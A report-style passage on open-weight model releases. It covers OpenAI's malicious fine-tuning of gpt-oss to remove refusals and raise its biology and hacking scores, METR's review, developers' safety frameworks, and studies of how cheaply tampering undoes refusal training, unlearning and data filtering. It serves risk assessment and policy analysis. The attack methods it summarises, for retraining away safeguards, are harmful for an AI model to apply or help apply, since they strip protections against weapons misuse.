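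The hardest weakness to fix is that Meta can rewrite the rules. Under the 2025 version, if Meta rated a model critical but found that other obstacles to a catastrophe remained, it could add those obstacles to the framework as new threat scenarios and then lower the rating to high. There is some logic to this, because a model that overcomes one of several obstacles may not enable a catastrophe, but it allowed Meta to revise its test after seeing the result.

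Meta argues that its rules have to change as AI changes. In version 2 of its framework, it promises to review the rules at least once a year and publish an explanation of each change. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the revision "more rigorous" than the original, which is true of testing and reporting. But the executives who apply the framework also approve changes to it, and Meta dropped its promise to stop developing critical models after only fourteen months.

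A strict reading of the April text suggests that as Meta's models improve, more of them will be rated high risk before safeguards, and Meta will have to withhold their weights unless it can make the safeguards survive retraining. This forecast depends on Meta not changing the text when it wants to publish a model that fails its conditions.

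## OpenAI's worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI described the results in detail when it released the model. Under Meta's rules, testers also train a model in a dangerous subject before the company decides whether to publish its weights.

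Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. Those figures are weak evidence of what an attacker could do after retraining the model. OpenAI's own researchers conducted the study, so the company was assessing its own product, although three outside reviewers commented on the method.

### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Meta's framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if its abilities would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. In self-improvement, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an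 assistant. No OpenAI model had reached the higher level, Critical, in 2025.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was below High in all three categories before any malicious training. OpenAI then asked two further questions:

- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology?

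The answers can differ. A model could stay below High and still be much better at biology than anything people could already download, or it could reach High while only matching a model that another company had published.

OpenAI left self-improvement out of the malicious training because it thought gpt-oss was so far below High in that category that a little more fine-tuning would not raise it to that level.

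### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. To play this role, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. They used the same software that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models.

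They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.

The researchers then trained separate versions of gpt-oss for biology and hacking. They taught the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on biology questions that included material from human experts. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they gave it extra training on that. They trained the hacking version on 264 security puzzles, giving it a computer terminal and a web browser but blocking websites that contained the answers.

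The researchers mainly compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below High. If the worst-case version was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the hosted model with clever requests.

OpenAI also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not maliciously fine-tune these models or let them browse the web, so the tests probably understated what an attacker could do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss improved on them.

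### The biology results

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Papernotes' summary of the study, lists the scores from the study's charts. The table shows these scores, as percentages, beside the expert scores that OpenAI used for comparison.

| Test | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Best Chinese open model | o3, no refusals, with browsing | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
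| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people mostly learn by working in the field. The 80% expert score comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for individual experts.

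In the long-answer test, models write about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another AI model grades their answers. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals raised its score to 62.5, and the rest of the training added nine points. Every model in the table that answered far outscored the experts, so the test does little to show which models are more dangerous.

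The other two tests measure how well a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses 52 that scientists wrote up from their own work and that aren't online. Even with targeted training, gpt-oss gained less than three points on either test and still scored well below the experts. OpenAI's case that the model was below High in biology relies mainly on these two results. OpenAI added that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

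The fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 were about level on the tacit knowledge test, and o3 was clearly better at troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but o3 is ahead in the listed scores and the model card.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also tested the models by hand and on longer tasks, and found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall.

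OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance open-weight models in biology. The table supports this for the first two tests, where a Chinese model came close to gpt-oss or beat it. The conclusion is less convincing for TroubleshootingBench, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7 and the best rival scored 18.4. Even before malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was ahead by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

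Marginal risk depends on what others have already released, so OpenAI's answer also depended on when it ran the tests. When testing began, DeepSeek R1 was the main open-weight rival, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss before those two models, the same scores would have looked like a larger advance.

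The study also gives some evidence about filtering dangerous material out of training data. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological documents from gpt-oss's data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. After both models were trained not to refuse, they performed about equally well in biology. Halving the data had no obvious protective effect, though the result also suggests that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data.

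### The hacking results

In the security puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a chain of steps. No model completed an attack on any of them without hints.

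Malicious fine-tuning helped less with hacking than with biology because the original gpt-oss never refused a request in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing didn't help much either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. The model usually failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

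An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. A well-funded group might manage that many if it were using its own machines to search public code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would be much more likely to attract attention.

### From the scores to the release

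OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI says the troubleshooting scores were below its "indicative thresholds", but the Group did not apply a published formula to reach its rating. Under the framework, the rating also depends on judgement about the threats, the safeguards and the quality of the tests. The comparison with o3 made that judgement easier, because OpenAI had already rated o3, which was generally at least as capable.

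A High rating would very likely have stopped the release, though neither the study nor the model card states this. The framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models. Less than three weeks before gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, even though it treated it as High in biology. But the main safeguard for gpt-oss was the model's refusals, which OpenAI's researchers had just trained away in testing.

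If malicious fine-tuning had raised gpt-oss to 60% on ProtocolQA and 40% on TroubleshootingBench, the model would have beaten the expert scores and o3 on both tests. OpenAI could then no longer have used o3's rating to argue that gpt-oss was below High. The Group would probably have rated the fine-tuned model High, which would have left OpenAI to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that survives retraining.

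The effect of a large lead over other open-weight models would have been harder to predict. OpenAI wrote that it gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights. But it published no figure for what counted as a "significant" advance, and a model below the High threshold could have passed the framework's test however large its lead.

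On release day, OpenAI also launched a public challenge to find flaws in the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Any findings would come too late to affect the decision to release them.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of the study, but wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

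METR saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. It also met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The early results it received were for o4-mini because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first.

OpenAI limited the review to improvements its staff could make within 14 working days. METR did not assess all of gpt-oss's abilities or advise on whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so a favourable review of the method was not an endorsement of the release.

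METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Many concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the expert scores on OpenAI's three other biology tests but fallen short on this one. If a model's score on ProtocolQA could decide its rating, an error in the test could lead OpenAI to publish a model it should have withheld.

OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so it corrected the test and retested all the models. It gave gpt-oss more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures and added TroubleshootingBench. It also described its imagined attacker more clearly and reported how much of a model's failure was due to refusals.

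OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR considered five of its urgent recommendations implemented and one partly addressed. In total, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, arguing that the test was imperfect but measured something the others didn't. It also declined to rerun every test with a setup that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

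OpenAI partly addressed METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. When METR raised the request again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, explain the reasons for them or describe how it had registered them.

The most serious gap in the review is that OpenAI didn't publish its thresholds before the tests. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored 28.2 on ProtocolQA and that experts scored 54, but they can't tell what score would have changed OpenAI's decision. Publishing the thresholds first would also have made it harder for OpenAI to adjust them afterwards.

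### How long the result holds

OpenAI's fine-tuning probably went further than most attackers could have gone in 2025, since few had comparable software or expert data, but the results do not establish the limit of what gpt-oss could be made to do. The training sets were small, and the hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic tools, although earlier research had found that dividing a task among several AI agents can improve results. They also thought that training on the biological documents OpenAI had filtered out might add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

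Outside researchers have achieved larger gains from similar training. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports improvements of up to 11.6 percentage points on public hacking tests after training on only 486 examples. This result is only loosely comparable with OpenAI's, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and may have had less room to improve. Still, it is a reason not to treat OpenAI's small gain as an upper limit.

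The study also left out attackers who use a model that someone with more money has retrained. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could download them without paying for any of the training.

The hardware for running the model improves too. OpenAI used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its new chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026). As chips become faster and cheaper to run, an attacker can more easily afford hundreds of attempts at the same task.

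o3 quickly became outdated as a ​point of comparison. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, another hacking test, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

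This makes OpenAI's argument hard to reuse, though it did not make gpt-oss more dangerous. In August 2025 a developer could establish that its open-weight model was below the High threshold by showing that it was no better than o3. A strong model released in late 2026 would easily beat o3, so its developer would have to compare it with the High threshold directly. Other developers cannot make that comparison in the same way without OpenAI's internal thresholds.

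Some open-weight models may already be past that threshold. OpenAI has rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in the summer of 2026, and a few earlier models High in cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Mozilla lists the open-weight Kimi K3 at 88.3 and Sol at 88.8. Terminal work is not the same as hacking, and developers ran most of the tests in Mozilla's comparison themselves. But if the two models are anywhere near as close at hacking, Kimi K3 would probably fail OpenAI's test for gpt-oss.

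### OpenAI's open releases since August 2025

OpenAI's main open-weight language release since then is gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss for checking content against safety rules. Cisco tested it as an ordinary chatbot, although it isn't intended for that use, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way.

In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user was still asking for a new gpt-oss model based on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's flagship models were all hosted, so the company seems to have had no stronger open-weight release on which to repeat the full test.

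It is unclear whether another developer has repeated OpenAI's worst-case tests in similar detail. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, a much stronger model than gpt-oss, included no scores from such tests.

OpenAI's current flagships would be very unlikely to pass these tests. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. To publish the weights of such a model, OpenAI would have to abandon the reasoning behind the gpt-oss release.

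A smaller model might still pass the tests, which would let OpenAI publish a successor to gpt-oss while withholding the weights of its best model. But that option may not last. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach the High capability level, and developers would then need new ways to stop people from retraining them to cause harm.

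## What other developers say about releasing weights

Meta and OpenAI both try to find out what an attacker could do with a model's weights before publishing them. In their written policies, most other developers describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous and how they will protect the weights from theft, but they do not treat publication as a separate decision.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that AI companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Eleven include measures to secure the weights. Conditions for publishing weights are not among the nine common elements METR identifies.

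| Developer | Capability threshold? | What the policy covers about weights | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Theft | Keeps strong safeguards in place; delays the model in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Theft | Halts deployment or development if safeguards are not ready |
| xAI | Yes | Theft | Halts deployment if safeguards are not ready |
| Amazon | Yes | Theft | No public deployment without "appropriate" safeguards |
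| Nvidia | No | Theft | No threshold, but some conditions for halting development |
| Z.AI | Recommended only | Publication | Suspends the release |
| Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not among METR's twelve | – | – |

The entries for Google DeepMind, xAI and Nvidia describe their policies as of December 2025, and these may have changed since.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the first level for weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, but a threshold designed for frontier models is unlikely to affect them.

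xAI relies more than most companies on numerical test scores, though it describes them as thresholds it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Having a policy is also weak evidence of careful practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. So did DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last.

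Nvidia assesses risk partly by a model's intended use. Intended use is a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the model decides how to use it.

There seems to be no public case of any of these ten developers abandoning a release of weights because the model crossed a written threshold. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for testing, then published them. The lack of cases doesn't show that the thresholds are too weak, since Anthropic and Google have not tried to publish the weights of their strongest models and so had no such release to abandon.

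### Guarding weights and publishing them

Read literally, a promise to guard weights against theft still allows a company to publish them. METR describes weight security as keeping the weights from "unauthorized actors", and a company that publishes a model authorises everyone to have its weights.

The reason for promising to prevent theft also rules out publication. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent. It guards the weights because a criminal who stole them could run the model without filters or account checks. If the developer published the weights, that criminal could download the same file without breaking in. The developer can't consistently hold that the theft would be dangerous and the publication acceptable, so for a model above the threshold, a promise to prevent theft implies a promise to withhold the weights. For a model below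 it, the developer may guard the weights only to protect its investment, and could stop at any time.

This argument weakens once another company has published the weights of an equally capable model. A thief would then gain little by stealing the first developer's weights, and releasing them would add little to the public's ability to do harm. A developer that measures marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what is already available, could therefore relax its rules on both securing weights and releasing them.

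Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it plans to protect its weights. In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company proposed requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. The plans were non-binding, and in May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Even so, a company that works this hard to stop ordinary thieves from taking its weights is very unlikely to publish them.

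### What Anthropic has promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models above that threshold, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and a continuing search for jailbreaks.

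The classifiers and access controls would not apply to a downloaded copy, so Anthropic could not release the weights of a model above this threshold without breaking its own plan. However, the table of thresholds mentions only theft and misuse of the company's products.

The policy has three further thresholds, which cover the design of new chemical or biological weapons, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and AI that can automate research. At the higher levels, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights even from well-funded and well-staffed attackers.

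That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic now separates such recommendations from its own plans. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It now says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

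Anthropic still makes one conditional promise to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The research threshold is also very high. Crossing it requires either a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of progress, roughly a doubling of its pace, to which AI has contributed.

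Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report if the argument that rivals would create the same danger anyway plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Most other decisions need approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer.

None of this explains why Anthropic publishes no weights at all, since its oldest Claude models almost certainly fall below every threshold in the policy.

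### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld both the weights of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and public access to it as a hosted service. Anthropic considered the model a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had been able to use Mythos Preview before the public had anything similar.

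An open-weight developer can copy the first stage, as Z.AI did when it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before anyone else. It can't copy the second in the same way, because people who download a model don't have to pass risky requests to a weaker one. If the developer judges its model too dangerous without that safeguard, it has to keep the weights private.

Anthropic's written thresholds probably did not force it to restrict Mythos Preview in April, since none of the four in the current policy is about hacking. Earlier that month, on 2 April, Anthropic had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause work on a model even when the policy didn't require it. The case is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will give up sales for safety, at least for a couple of months, but weaker evidence that the policy would make less cautious managers do the same.

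### Amazon's policy and Ergo

Amazon is an important test because it has written thresholds and also publishes its best model. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the company promises that a model which meets or exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research.

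Posting weights for anyone to download is public deployment on any ordinary reading, so the promise should apply to Ergo. The promise is much harder to keep for a downloadable model because an attacker can train away its refusals. Amazon should publish weights only for models below all three thresholds, unless it considers refusals enough.

Amazon has published assessments of two earlier models, both of which are hosted. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Amazon judged Nova Premier to be below the weapons threshold after tests involving outside specialists. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues at Amazon published an evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite in all three areas.

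It is unclear whether Amazon has published an equivalent assessment for Ergo. At launch, Amazon compared Ergo with other models on twelve tests of coding, science, machine learning and office work, none of which measures help with weapons or hacking. The test closest to one of Amazon's own thresholds is FrontierML, a machine-learning test on which Ergo scored 24.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. These scores suggest that Ergo is well short of automating AI research, but they aren't evidence about the other two thresholds.

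The Nova results can't substitute for results on Ergo, because Amazon tested the Nova models as hosted services, and Ergo is newer and built for long software tasks. Skill at writing software overlaps with skill at hacking, so a published result on hacking would be the most useful, preferably from a test done after malicious fine-tuning.

### Chinese developers and Mistral

Z.AI helped write the only one of these documents that deals mainly with open weights, a framework published in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model freely only if the risk would stay acceptable after somebody removed its safeguards or retrained it to do harm. For yellow-zone models, they recommend staged release or access for vetted users. Red-zone models have crossed a red line, and a developer should reassess them before any release.

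Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds for open-weight models should be lower than those for hosted ones, because a release reaches every kind of user at once, from hobbyists to well-funded attackers. They would set the thresholds by weighing three sources of danger (where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do) against society's ability to withstand the harm.

This last factor could let a developer publish a more dangerous model once defences have improved. It is hard to apply to open weights, though, because they become available in every country on the same day. A hospital system with good security may be ready for a model that would do great damage elsewhere. A cautious developer would have to set its threshold by the least prepared places the model could reach, and the framework has no rule for doing that.

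The framework consists of recommendations that Z.AI has not clearly committed to following. It came out about three months after GLM-5.3, so it can't have governed that release, although Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice.

Z.AI (then called Zhipu) and Mistral were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish policies with thresholds for severe risk. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve published policies, none of them from Z.AI or Mistral.

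In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, also signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised safety teams and testing in general terms, which is some evidence that they accept the need for both. The commitment to testing does not specify which results would stop a release.

Moonshot AI's choices matter most because its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest model anyone can download, but it is also the hardest developer to assess. The company did not sign the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether it has published any assessment of dangerous abilities for Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, or tested what an attacker could do with either model by retraining it. It may have run such tests privately, but outsiders still could not tell what it would consider too dangerous to release.

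### How many developers are bound

Six of the thirteen leading developers have published conditions that could stop a release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon. Each company wrote its own conditions and can change them. California's Senate Bill 53 adds some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds and comply with it, but the companies choose the thresholds.

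The other seven are Nvidia, Z.AI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Reflection. Nvidia had no capability threshold when METR checked, and Z.AI has helped to recommend one. The last five were not among METR's twelve. Some of them may have adopted conditions since. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk.

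Five of the six developers that have published a condition on releasing weights already withhold their best model's weights. Of the seven developers that release their best model's weights, only Amazon is clearly bound by a condition it has stated.

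## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Under their own rules, Meta and Amazon can each publish a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. Conditions like these would seldom force developers to withhold a model if they had safeguards that nobody could remove from downloaded weights. Without such safeguards, a developer whose model crosses a threshold has to keep the weights private or break its own rules.

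A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, train it to resist later alteration, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or publish a weaker version.

### Refusals and tamper-resistant training

In refusal training, developers show a model many harmful requests paired with refusals until it also refuses new ones. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so further training can make that knowledge accessible again.

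*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. The study tried many settings for each attack and counted only results in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Each model had at least one attack that worked on it, leaving it above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests.

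The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the scale measures compliance more than ability. A small model that complies with a request for help with a weapon may give useless advice. But for a model that can give useful advice, the result means that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to help safeguards survive further training by attackers. In one version, developers simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack makes little progress. Another, called unlearning, tries to erase or scramble what the model has learned about a subject. Inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, a step being one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers did the attacking, the best methods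 lasted only several hundred steps. The more resistant methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Outsiders have not confirmed any method that would permanently preserve refusals in a model such as Muse Spark Open, and they have few results to check. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

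### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never acquired, and has to teach it to the model instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes for a longer-lasting safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using all the text for some models and a version without material related to biological weapons for others.

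The filter searched each document for terms taken from papers on dangerous biology. Under the strictest setting, the researchers removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8–9% of the total. Under a lighter setting, used only in the last stage of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

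O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, those trained on filtered data scored about the same as random guessing. The filtered-data models performed normally on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after the initial training could withstand. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid one of the leading alternatives, but had no effect on the protection from filtering.

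OpenAI had less success when it filtered the data for gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic within it. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic, perhaps because toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts found in only a few documents.

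### How much it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, even with ten thousand training steps. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, but only one such person would have to do it.

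O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but think obtaining the text may be the main obstacle. Their materials, including the test questions, had cost another team more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

Maiwald and colleagues examined a case where the attacker does have the data. They trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and left out proteins from viruses. This filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size, but their performance on other proteins barely changed. Restoring the lost abilities cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

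A model can also indirectly learn some of the knowledge withheld from its training. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports signs that the model still learned something about what makes a virus virulent.

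In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published the most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance*, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the published *Deep Ignorance* models and found that preparation requiring few resources could let an attacker eliminate the advantage of filtering, and that an unfiltered model could be made to relearn more slowly than a filtered one. The attacks were short and repeated only three times, but the researchers also proved that the absence of information from a model's weights cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. A developer would therefore need evidence from attacks on the particular model it wanted to publish.

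Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, improved the filter by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents made it only as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. These figures measure the model's knowledge at release, and teaching it the subject afterwards takes far less compute than they might suggest.

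Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights once, making the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

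| Parameters | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Document filtering plus unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold as the models got larger, which is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model in the first place. (These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers measured correct answers to difficult questions.)

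All of these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Larger models might be harder to teach a missing subject, as the DETER results suggest, or they might learn it from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues say it is still unknown whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether any method can make tampering difficult enough to matter.

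Developers also have to filter the training data before most of the training. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a finished model, filtering would mean training again from the start. A company that wants to publish a model safely would have to plan the filtering months ahead, before it knows how capable the model will be.

### Supplying the missing material at run time

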